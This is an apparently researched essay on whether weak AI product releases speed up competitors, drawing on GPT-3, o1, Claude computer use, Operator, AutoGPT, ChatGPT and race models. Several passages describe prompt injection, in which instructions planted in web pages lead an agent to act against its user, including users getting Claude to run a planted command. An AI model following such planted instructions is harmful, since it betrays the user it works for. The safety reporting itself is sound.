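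Firms with better evidence of their own reacted less to other firms' failures. Krieger found no detectable reaction to phase II failures among owners of drugs in phase III, the final and usually largest trials. These owners were in much the same position as the rival at 0.97. This supports the premise that leading developers learn little from a weak release, provided they have already tested the capability themselves rather than merely expected it.

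The discouraging effect of a weak AI agent is probably smaller than the effect Krieger measured for the most similar drugs. A drug that fails in phase II has often failed for good, but a developer that releases a clumsy agent usually plans a better version within months. Competitors know this, so they have less reason to treat the agent's mistakes as evidence against the whole approach.

Encouraging signals from rivals also influence drug companies, but don't always improve their choices. Cambridge Judge Business School described a study of more than 9,000 projects at the 15 largest companies over 17 years. Information from a rival that had not yet completed phase II made a company more likely to choose a project for development, but the chosen projects were no more likely to win approval. AI developers may make the same mistake. If the release of a weak agent leads five companies to pursue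 an approach that later fails, it may have slowed the field down.

Information can also slow firms by giving them a reason to wait. After a 2017 rule required drug companies in the United States to disclose trial results, trials took longer to complete, possibly because companies were waiting to learn from competitors. AI developers have less reason to wait if they expect to lose customers or staff by releasing later than their rivals.

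Rivals may learn more from a model's novelty than from its quality. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) linked drug candidates to molecularly similar ones that followed, and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successes. By analogy, rivals could learn more from a leading developer's first public desktop agent than from a slightly better agent a year later. The analogy is loose because computer use was new as a product but much less new as a research idea.

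### GPT-3 and the developers that followed it

The closest thing to a measurement in AI is a study of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained at a scale few people expected in 2020. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier of the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined how GPT-3 and similar models spread among developers. Cottier argued that Google and DeepMind, then separate AI laboratories, already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but had not realised how useful these models were or how predictably they would improve if made larger.

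If that is right, GPT-3 is a counterexample to the view that leading rivals have little to learn. They knew that language models existed and were building larger ones, but they learned from OpenAI's result that a much larger model was worth the expense. Even experts can lack this kind of information, which is about whether a model is worth building as well as whether it can be built.

Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, tried to put a number on the surprise by asking when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3, had they made their forecasts just before its paper appeared in May 2020. The estimate combines three methods:

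| Method | Expected date, compared with the actual one | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average of several trends in training computation | 25 months later | 30% |
| Upper range of the trend for language models | 2 months later | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 months later | 20% |

The first method extends the past growth trend in training computation until it reaches GPT-3's level. The second takes into account that the most ambitious projects commonly use about ten times as much computation as the trend predicts. By that measure, GPT-3 was hardly early. The third relies on a remark from someone who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The weighted average of the three estimates is 11 months, and Cottier gave a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months.

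That interval is too narrow. Cottier acknowledged that it should probably be wider, because the first two methods use the same data and their errors are likely to be related. It also leaves out the central estimates of two of the three methods, 2 and 25 months. The bounds for the individual estimates, ten months either side, come from about one standard deviation of the trend results, which would normally cover around two thirds of cases, not 90%. GPT-3 probably came early, but how early is uncertain by a couple of years.

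Cottier then estimated that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11-month figure and lowered it because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018 and because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive engineering but not surprising. The researcher behind the third method thought GPT-3 had sped up other laboratories by about a year. Cottier widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what the two companies had planned.

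So the six-month figure is a judgement based on computing trends and a few conversations, and the people in those conversations disagreed. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, said that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, months before GPT-3's paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind was already working on the capability, but apparently not as hard as it could have been. The premise about leading rivals tends not to account for this situation.

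DeepMind's publication dates made its response to GPT-3 look slower than it was. It finished training Gopher, its own larger model, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not describe it publicly for another year, so the response appeared to take about a year and a half. OpenAI had also waited to publish. Cottier's best guess is that it finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have published four months sooner than it did. A senior member of the company recalled the wait as tense because a competitor might have published first, but the first comparable model anyone announced, HyperClova from the South Korean company Naver, came a year after GPT-3.

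The release accounts for only part of the six months. Cottier could not tell whether DeepMind and Google reacted to private information about GPT-3, to the GPT-3 paper or to the excitement that followed. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) attributed the spread of large models partly to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance. OpenAI had published its paper on these laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. A company that took the scaling laws paper seriously had a reason to train a larger model even if nobody released one.

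Access seems to have mattered more for public attention. OpenAI deliberately wrote the GPT-3 paper in a dull style and published it without a blog post. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply after 11 July 2020, when people with early access through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets other software use the model, began posting demonstrations. Toby Shevlane, whose research Cottier cites, collected about 63,000 tweets from that month and found that the most popular ones showed GPT-3 writing working code. Many people evidently hadn't learned about these abilities from the paper, though specialists could have learned most of this there.

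Most of the groups that noticed GPT-3 could not build a comparable model. Doing so took roughly $1 million to $10 million for computing power, along with engineers who could train a model across many machines. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, tried to reproduce GPT-3 but could not get enough chips. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy it, came out 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Christiano argued that a small group may learn far more from a release than DeepMind does, but such a group may still be unable to act on what it learns.

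Claude's computer use surprised specialists less than GPT-3 had, since others were already working on desktop agents. Six months is therefore probably far too high an estimate of what OpenAI learned from it. The leading developers could learn even less about feasibility from AutoGPT, since it ran on a model that one of them had made. But AutoGPT did show how many people wanted to try an agent, which was evidence of value that OpenAI could not have got by testing GPT-4 in private.

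### What o1 revealed about reasoning

OpenAI published a paper explaining how it had built GPT-3. It was more secretive about o1-preview, which it released on 12 September 2024. o1-preview works through a problem at length before answering, and it was strong at mathematics, so it was not a weak release. It is still a useful case because OpenAI let people see the results while keeping much of the method hidden.

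Outsiders could test o1-preview and confirm that giving a model more computing time to think improved its answers. But Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI had decided to hide the chains of thought, and The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted that users got only a summary. This withheld both clues about the method and material that others could have used to train their own models.

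Ten weeks later, on 20 November, the Chinese company DeepSeek opened access to R1-Lite-Preview. Users could read the model's reasoning as it worked, and DeepSeek claimed that it matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* noted that the company had published neither a model card nor details of the training.

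There are good reasons to think that DeepSeek had a head start before o1-preview came out, which makes its later progress weaker evidence of how much a competitor can do once it knows that something works. According to IBM's *DeepSeek*, DeepSeek had concentrated on models for mathematics and programming since November 2023. That same month, press coverage of the crisis over OpenAI's leadership described a project called Q*. Many people later took Q* to be the origin of o1, and it seems to have dated from that summer. A competitor that followed the news therefore had a hint about reasoning models ten months before it could test one.

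These dates don't show when DeepSeek began its own reasoning project, and o1's effect depends on that. If the project was nearly finished in September, DeepSeek may have learned little from o1 beyond the score it had to match. If DeepSeek was still choosing between approaches, seeing o1 work could have saved it months of doubt. Measured from the summer of 2023, DeepSeek was well over a year behind OpenAI, so the ten weeks between the two releases are very weak evidence of how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a competing model.

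DeepSeek supplied the missing information about the method in January 2025, when it released the full R1. It had built R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the previous month. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reported that anyone could download R1, modify it and train new models on its outputs, and that the accompanying paper described the training in detail. Other developers had known since September that a reasoning model could work, and just over four months later they could read how to build one.

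## How rivals change their plans after a release

A company can hurry because of a competitor's product even if it learns nothing from that product. Its customers may ask why it has nothing similar, and its managers may worry about losing staff or investors. Irving recalled that GPT-3 spurred DeepMind on, although the company was already scaling up its language models.

A company in a hurry can launch sooner, move staff and computing power to the project, or cut its tests short. People tend to call all three racing, but their effects on the timeline differ a lot.

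Suppose a company finishes training an agent in November and launches it in January instead of March. Its customers get the agent two months earlier, but the agent is no better, and the company starts training the next one on the same day it would have otherwise. Earlier feedback and revenue may help a little, but the researchers who built the agent may have to spend the weeks before the launch getting it ready for customers.

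A rival that moves staff and chips to agents speeds up its work on agents, but the effect on AI as a whole depends on where they came from. If ten engineers move from advertising software, AI research gains ten people. If they instead leave the team training the next general model, agents improve sooner but that model arrives later, which could even delay advanced AI.

A competitor that cuts tests in response to a release can launch its own model earlier, by however long those tests would have taken. This speeds up research only if the tests were delaying the next model, or if the testers and their chips are then moved to research. The main harm is that more faults reach the public. A release could therefore make every competitor less careful without making advanced AI arrive any sooner.

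### Computer use and the agents that followed it

Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld in the category where a model sees only screenshots, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps per task. The higher score is still under a third of what people achieve. Claude had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the 22 October 2024 launch, Claude accidentally stopped one recording, losing all the footage, and in another it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

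Anthropic said it released early because it wanted feedback from developers and preferred to encounter safety problems before its models became dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. Neither reason involves competitors, though a company under competitive pressure might well not mention that pressure. One safety problem it had already identified was prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

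OpenAI was reportedly building a similar agent eight months before Anthropic launched its own. Reuters' *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks* (2024) relayed a report of 7 February 2024 from The Information, a technology news site with sources inside the large AI companies. The Information described software that would click, move the cursor and type in different apps, for example to copy data from a document into a spreadsheet, which is roughly what Anthropic later launched. According to the same report, OpenAI was already hurrying because rivals such as Google were catching up with ChatGPT.

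Google's project became public four days after Anthropic's release. Three people with direct knowledge of the project told The Information that Google was developing an agent, code-named Project Jarvis, that takes over a web browser to do research, buy products or book flights. Google planned to preview it as early as December, with its next Gemini model. Bloomberg's *Google to Preview AI That Takes Over PCs, Information Says* (2024) added that the plans were tentative.

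| Date | Event | Days from Anthropic's release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | The Information reports on OpenAI's agent | 258 before |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic releases computer use | 0 |
| 26 October 2024 | The Information reports on Google's Project Jarvis | 4 after |
| 13 November 2024 | OpenAI's leaders tell staff that its agent will come out in January | 22 after |
| 11 December 2024 | Google shows its agent and opens it to trusted testers | 50 after |
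| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI releases its agent, Operator | 93 after |

By December, Google had renamed Jarvis, according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*. Albergotti (2024), who saw it at Google's headquarters, reported in Semafor that only the company's trusted testers could use it, so for nearly everyone this was an announcement rather than a release.

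OpenAI's release of Operator was narrow, and Operator was probably weak at some of the tasks OpenAI offered it for. OpenAI limited it to Pro subscribers in the United States, who paid $200 a month (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). OpenAI reported that the underlying model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, against 22.0% for the previous best (*Computer-Using Agent*, 2025). In a few sample tasks that OpenAI published, each attempted ten times, Operator built a shopping list in a to-do app every time but found a house that met a buyer's requirements only three times. It found a suitable concert hall in London eight times when the instructions included hints about how to use the website, and three times when they didn't.

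### Whether Anthropic's release changed anyone's schedule

Nobody at Google or OpenAI appears to have said that Anthropic's release sped up or delayed their schedule, so any conclusion about its effect has to rest mostly on the dates.

Google's plans are easier to interpret. A company can't conceive, name and schedule a product in four days, and Google then kept to its December date. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai wrote that Google had been investing in more agentic models over the past year. Google also tied the preview to the launch of Gemini 2.0, which it is unlikely to have moved for a browser agent. It may still have added people to the project during those seven weeks, or shown the agent in a rougher state than it would have liked. Google admitted that Mariner was slow and not always accurate.

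An effect on OpenAI's schedule is harder to rule out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024) reported that OpenAI's leaders had told a staff meeting on 13 November that Operator would come out in January, both as a research preview and through the company's API. OpenAI had several agent projects, and the browser agent was the closest to completion. OpenAI kept to the January date, so if Anthropic's release changed the schedule, it most likely did so in the 22 days before that meeting. OpenAI also released less than it had planned, since the API version was not yet available on launch day.

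The only schedule change that reporters found was a delay. In January 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had held its agent back because of prompt injection, according to an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024). In November OpenAI was already planning to launch in January, so it had presumably given up on an earlier launch before the staff meeting. If so, a security problem determined the date, and a competitor's launch with the same problem unsolved did not persuade OpenAI to go ahead.

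Landymore, in *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, cites The Information's report that OpenAI employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude to prompt injection. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, complained that his company would have received "tons of hate" for a release like Anthropic's. People can disapprove of a competitor and still hurry to catch up with it. Zaremba's remark also suggests that the first release could make later ones easier, since whoever goes first takes most of the criticism. But Claude's launch may also have made OpenAI more cautious. Users soon got Claude to run a command they had planted on a web page, which showed OpenAI how its own agent might fail in public.

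OpenAI doesn't appear to have skipped safety testing before it released Operator. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes attacks by outside testers and evaluations of risks involving weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse banking transactions. A second model monitored the screen for suspicious content and could pause the agent. In one early internal session, the agent recognised all but one of the prompt injections. Prompt injection is the sort of problem a company in a panic would have ignored, though the published tests don't show what OpenAI would have tested with another three months.

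Anthropic's release may have influenced Operator's design more than its release date. In *Introducing Operator*, Willison (2025) thought the interface looked very similar to Anthropic's October demonstration. Copying a layout saves some design work but doesn't improve the underlying model.

Not every agent that came out that autumn was a response to Claude's. Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived*, published on the day of the release, described Anthropic as one of dozens of companies building agents. Microsoft and Asana announced theirs that same day, and Salesforce planned to make its own generally available the following week. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* described another cluster in January, when Google, Perplexity and OpenAI all released consumer agents within two days. Companies sometimes time their launches to take attention from each other, but this usually moves a launch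 by only a few days.

On this evidence, Anthropic's release had no visible effect on Google's launch date. It could have moved OpenAI's by a few weeks at most, unless OpenAI had originally planned to launch much later than January, which is possible but doesn't fit well with the reported delay. The release may also have led rivals to transfer staff, which is what would have sped up the research. That is harder to rule out, because nobody reports it when a company moves five engineers to its agent team.

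### Google's code red and the rush after OpenClaw

Google reacted very differently to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai had upended the work of many groups, and Google had reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build and launch AI products in time for a conference in May. In January 2023 the newspaper described plans for more than 20 new products, a version of search with a chatbot, and a "green lane" to get products through ethics reviews faster. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023. In April it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

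Within five months of ChatGPT's release, Google had brought forward its own chatbot launch, moved staff and shortened reviews. It already knew that chatbots were possible, because it had built one called LaMDA, but it learned from ChatGPT that a great many people wanted to use one and that some of them might stop using its search engine, which earned most of its money. It is less clear how much Google's response sped up AI research rather than its products. Moving trust and safety specialists onto a chatbot launch doesn't improve the next model. The merger of Google's two AI laboratories probably did more for research, although Google had other reasons to combine them, since both were expensive.

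Computer use didn't threaten anyone's revenue in this way. Anthropic offered it to developers, and one newsletter writer cited by Axios paid $4 for a research task that took the tool 15 minutes. If OpenAI or Google had reorganised in response, the news would probably have leaked, because reporters heard about OpenAI's staff meeting from sources on the day it took place. The lack of any such story is fairly good evidence against another code red, but not against smaller changes.

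An unreliable product can still prompt rivals to rush out their own versions. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that gives a language model full control of a computer, with no guardrails by default. In 2026 Tech Brew reported that every major AI company was racing to build a safer version for businesses, even though most agents kept making mistakes. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said at its annual conference that every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy" and presented NemoClaw, software meant to make such agents more reliable and secure.

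This is probably the best case for the view that weak releases make rivals hurry. But OpenClaw, like AutoGPT before it, is software built around models that other companies had trained. The companies that rushed to answer it were mostly adding security and packaging to a capability they already had. Anthropic, for example, had been selling computer use for well over a year. Such a rush can put agents into many more offices within months without changing when the next generation of models arrives. The rush would speed up research if companies answered OpenClaw by putting more staff and chips into training agents, but a report that they are all racing doesn't show whether they did.

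The releases of ChatGPT and OpenClaw suggest that large companies respond more to signs of demand than to test scores. An agent that often fails can still produce those signs if enough people enjoy trying it. The amount of work it saves is then a poor guide to how competitors will react.

### Announcing a model without releasing it

When a rival can both read about a product and test it, it is hard to tell which prompted its reaction. The two can be partly separated in the case of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations got access for defensive work.

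A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its own model adapted for defensive security work, and offered it to users it had vetted. Anthropic's announcement may have brought the launch forward, but a week is very short for training and testing even an adapted model, and OpenAI had started its programme of vetted access for security work in February. The announcement probably affected, at most, the launch date, how many people got access and how OpenAI presented the model.

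Mythos Preview was also an unusually strong model, so it is only partly comparable to a clumsy desktop agent. The case still shows that a rival can have a reason to respond publicly when hardly anyone can use the product. If Anthropic had shown videos of computer use in October 2024 but kept access closed, OpenAI's managers would have read much the same headlines. Closing access would have prevented outsiders from building on the agent and hidden some of its failures, but it might not have reduced the pressure on competitors much.

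Google's Project Mariner offers a rough comparison with Anthropic's release. Google announced it six weeks before Operator launched, but without general access. OpenAI already planned to launch in January and kept to that plan, just as it remained concerned about prompt injection after Anthropic's release. Because launches are planned months ahead, neither Google's announcement nor Anthropic's release seems to have had much chance to affect Operator's launch date.

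### What race models say about showing one's position

Game theorists have studied whether competitors in cases like these behave more carefully if they know how far along the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team slows itself down by being safer. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

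A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that both know the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ, whereas staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if

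s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to overtake. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.6 can choose a safety level of 0.6, but one that is ahead by 0.1 has to go down to 0.1, which carries a 90% chance of disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In the simplest case, two teams are at full enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each weighs its chance of winning against the chance that its win is safe, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%. If both capabilities become public, the leader's safety level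 equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. Openness makes the race safer only if the lead exceeds 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

That result depends partly on the assumption that the faster team always wins. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) by modeling races in which a small advantage in performance may raise a team's chance of winning only slightly. They found that when capabilities are revealed, teams that discover they are far apart take fewer risks, but teams that discover they are close may cut back on safety to get ahead. Whether openness raises or lowers the overall risk therefore depends on the details of the race.

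This implies that a weak release calms a race if it convinces the leader that its lead is larger than it thought, and intensifies the race if it convinces competitors that they are closer together than they thought. The second case occurs, for example, when a company that everyone believed to be far ahead releases a poor product, because rivals that had nearly given up now see a chance to win.

When Claude scored 22% on OSWorld in October 2024, OpenAI may already have had an unfinished agent that scored well above that. If so, Claude's result was good news, and OpenAI could take its time over prompt injection. If OpenAI's agent scored lower, the company had just learned that it was behind. Operator scored 38.1% three months later, which makes the first possibility somewhat more likely, but an agent can improve a lot in that time.

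The models leave out customers, investors and job applicants, which is a serious omission. These people see only what companies release, so a company may hurry because they think it is behind, even if it knows that it is ahead. Axios wrote that Anthropic had got ahead of OpenAI, when OpenAI may well have had a better agent that it hadn't released. Miller made the same point about Claude 3, that competitors respond to a perceived lead. The models also treat capability as given and are used to study how much safety the competing teams sacrifice. They are informative about reduced testing and early launches, but they can't show whether a release speeds up the research itself.

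*Racing to Ruin*, a more recent paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, examines when competitors stop. Clark, who works at Anthropic, summarised it in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Two firms improve a technology, and each improvement raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. The firm that stops first is betting that its rival will learn of this quickly and be rational enough to follow.

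With more transparency in this gamble, a firm gains more from stopping first, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also loses less by continuing while it waits for proof. When the firms trust each other moderately, a little more transparency can therefore prevent them from both stopping early as they otherwise would have, and only much more transparency restores that outcome. When they trust each other very little, they race until the disaster happens. At high levels of trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is roughly proportional to the square of the odds that a firm is irrational, so halving those odds cuts the chance to about a quarter.

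In this model, a release matters because it reveals a firm's intentions, and a weak product can reveal them as clearly as a strong one. Anthropic had a reputation for holding back, but it was the first frontier developer to release an agent that operates a computer, and the agent had a known security problem. A competitor that had been willing to wait as long as Anthropic also waited might reasonably have concluded that waiting was now pointless. The surprise among OpenAI's employees is a small sign that the release changed how they saw Anthropic. But there is no sign that OpenAI had been waiting for Anthropic, given that it had been working on its own agent since at least February.

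## Money, people and hype

A release can bring money and people into AI even if no competitor changes a launch date. Investors pay for promise as well as revenue, so a weak product may still attract investment. How much that speeds up the field depends on how much money a failing product can raise and how much progress that money buys.

### What investors respond to

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Simeon Campos, who favours slowing AI development, debated online whether ChatGPT had brought advanced AI closer. Campos argued that launching a product some months early brings advanced AI forward by at least as many months, because money, talent and demand for chips arrive sooner and then build on each other. Karnofsky thought this was a big leap, and described two ways investment might respond to a release.

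Investment may follow the best AI that people can see. ChatGPT impressed investors from its release on 30 November 2022, but GPT-4 would have impressed them anyway when it came out on 14 March 2023. If so, releasing ChatGPT before GPT-4 raised investment for about 15 weeks and made little difference afterwards.

The other possibility is that hype determines when money and people start moving into the field. Once investors and job-seekers are as excited as they are going to get, the only remaining delay is the months it takes to raise funds and the years it takes to train researchers. If ChatGPT started this process 15 weeks early, the money and people all arrived 15 weeks early, and the full 15 weeks count as a head start.

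Suppose the excitement raised investment by 20%, and that this made progress 10% faster. If the effect ended with GPT-4, the field gained about 10 days. If the release determined when the longer-term growth in money and people began, the field could have gained up to 15 weeks, though only if progress depended entirely on that growth. Karnofsky guessed that the actual gain was somewhere in between. He expected revenue to matter a lot, but thought the companies already at the frontier had enough money to work at nearly full speed between the two releases without the hype.

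If investment follows the best capability people can see, the premise that weak releases do little to speed up the field is roughly right, because a clumsy agent hardly raises that level and a better one soon replaces it. But if hype is enough to set off faster development, a clumsy agent can speed up the field just by exciting people.

### AutoGPT and the agent start-ups

Richards uploaded AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, 16 days after GPT-4 came out, and it gathered 44,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in seven days, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023). By mid-April a simpler agent called BabyAGI was popular too, according to the Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). BabyAGI's creator, Yohei Nakajima, was a partner at a venture capital firm who described himself as primarily an investor, and he was surprised that developers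 started running his code. His original version planned tasks but did not carry them out.

AutoGPT was also expensive for what it did. Xiao, whose company sells AI software, calculated that a step that filled GPT-4's memory cost about 29 cents, and that a small task often took 50 steps, or $14.40. This is a high estimate because many steps would have been shorter. But AutoGPT couldn't save a successful series of steps for reuse, so someone who had paid for a Christmas recipe had to pay as much again for a Thanksgiving one. Some users left it running overnight and found it still stuck in a loop the next morning.

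In November 2023, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues published *GAIA*, a careful test with 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding a clinical trial on a website and checking how many patients it enrolled. People got 92% right. AutoGPT was slow, and Mialon and colleagues called its results disappointing even compared with GPT-4 on its own. One of them worked for AutoGPT, so they had no obvious reason to be unfair to it.

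*Eliza* (2025), a paper about a later agent, lists AutoGPT's scores as 15% on the easiest questions, under 1% on the middle ones and 0% on the hardest. GPT-4 alone scored about 10%, 2% and 0%. The easiest questions take a person about six minutes. At a 15% success rate, a user would have to write the request and check the answer within 54 seconds to break even, which puts AutoGPT well below the usefulness threshold.

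Investors still funded AutoGPT. Richards formed a company around the project in 2023, and it hired most of the volunteers who maintained the code. The company reportedly raised $12 million that year (AI Engineer's *AutoGPT*, 2026). The venture capital firm Redpoint says it first invested in 2023, in the seed round (Redpoint's *AutoGPT*).

The makers of AgentGPT, the browser version, raised less. They had more than 500,000 users within weeks, but soon concluded that language models were not yet good enough for a general-purpose agent. After months of talking to users, they started selling a service that extracts data from websites. *Reworkd Raises $1.25M in Pre-Seed Funding* (Shrestha, 2023) announced the company's first round that July. A year later, *Reworkd Raises Seed Round, Bringing Total Funding to $4M+* (Shrestha, 2024) reported another $2.75 million. The company decided to close the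 product in February 2025.

AutoGPT's company survived by changing what it sold. By August 2026 it offered a platform on which businesses build automated workflows from ready-made blocks, combining AI with conventional software. It kept the original agent available as AutoGPT Classic. The project had about 186,900 GitHub stars by then, but starring a project takes one click, so the count is a better measure of attention than of use.

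These two companies raised about $16 million between them. Investors did fund products that didn't work, which disproves the strictest form of the premise, but the sum is small next to the $415 million that Adept, a start-up building agents to operate business software, had raised by the time Kahn wrote about BabyAGI. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* dates $350 million of that to March 2023. AutoGPT came out on March 30, so it can hardly have prompted the investment. Large sums were already going into agents, and a free tool may even have made some start-ups less attractive to investors. Kahn thought AutoGPT and its imitators could threaten both Adept and Inflection, another well-funded start-up trying to build a commercial assistant.

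Adept didn't succeed as an independent company either. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and several other co-founders and employees (Reuters, *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts*, 2024). Albergotti (2024) reported in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that the investors would recover their money and that about a third of the employees stayed. Amazon also licensed Adept's technology, and a senior Amazon executive told staff that this would speed up its work on agents. A failed start-up can therefore still add to progress by training people whom a larger company then hires. This may also have happened to some extent with AutoGPT, but nobody seems to have traced where its developers went.

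The hype attracted researchers as well as investors. By June 2023, *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) had compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Vicuna in an AutoGPT-style agent, while noting that it was still uncertain how well such agents worked. Research like this is probably easier to speed up than data centre construction, because a small team can start within weeks and needs only access to a model.

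This early work on agents probably contributed little to the later improvement. AutoGPT was a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model instructions, memory and tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested newer models in two scaffolds on 165 GAIA questions. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% in both, and replacing it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one of them raised the score to 64%. The scaffold mattered more for Claude Opus 4, which scored 65% in one and 58% in the other, although its settings may have differed. Better models, which AutoGPT's investors had not funded, therefore probably account for most of the improvement since AutoGPT's 5% average.

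### Estimates for ChatGPT

ChatGPT was useful to many people from the start, so its effect should be larger than that of any weak agent. In early 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that its release had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He thought it had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which included Google's code red. Habryka was arguing with Christiano, who had helped develop the training method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, about whether that research had done harm by making language models easier to sell.

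Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. He doubted that the response to ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, since investors were also paying for its programming and image models and for GPT-4. He also thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have noticed their mistake soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He wanted to know how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

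The disagreement shrank when Habryka explained what he was counting. He estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent within large companies such as Google and Microsoft. On that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Including ChatGPT's other effects, he guessed that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

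Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that much of the $10 billion would go directly into building more general AI, and guessed that each dollar would therefore speed up the timeline three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He also thought there was some chance that competition would make the effect much larger. The upper end of his range is slightly longer than the gap between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it can be right only if ChatGPT had some effect that GPT-4 would not have had when it was released.

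Campos made the largest estimate, but it was for a whole company rather than a single model. He guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a competitor. His estimate assumes that each month a product is released early brings advanced AI forward by at least a month. If Karnofsky is right that investment depends partly on the capabilities people can see, a product released three months early brings advanced AI forward by less than three months.

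All of these numbers are guesses, and Habryka and Christiano both called theirs rough. But if a product as popular as ChatGPT moved the timeline by weeks, a weak agent that attracted a thousandth as much money probably moved it by minutes or hours, at least through investment.

### Whether so many causes can fit

Christiano had a more general objection to large estimates like Habryka's. Besides ChatGPT, AI investment in 2023 depended on GPT-3, OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI and the unexpected success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He argued that if people attribute a huge effect to each of these, they end up explaining far more variation in investment than there is.

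Habryka replied with a rough estimate that investment might vary by about 50% from year to year, with about half of that variation depending on which products succeed. For a total of $200 billion to $500 billion, $50 billion to $125 billion would then depend on product success. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of this, which he thought plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

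Christiano then corrected his own objection, because the sizes of independent effects don't simply add up. Some effects raise investment and others lower it, so they partly cancel. Their variances do add up, and each variance is the square of the effect's typical variation. If 100 independent causes each typically move investment by $10 billion in one direction or the other, the total variance is 100 × 10² = 10,000, and the typical overall variation is the square root of that, or $100 billion. Adding the sizes of the 100 effects would give $1,000 billion, which is ten times as much.

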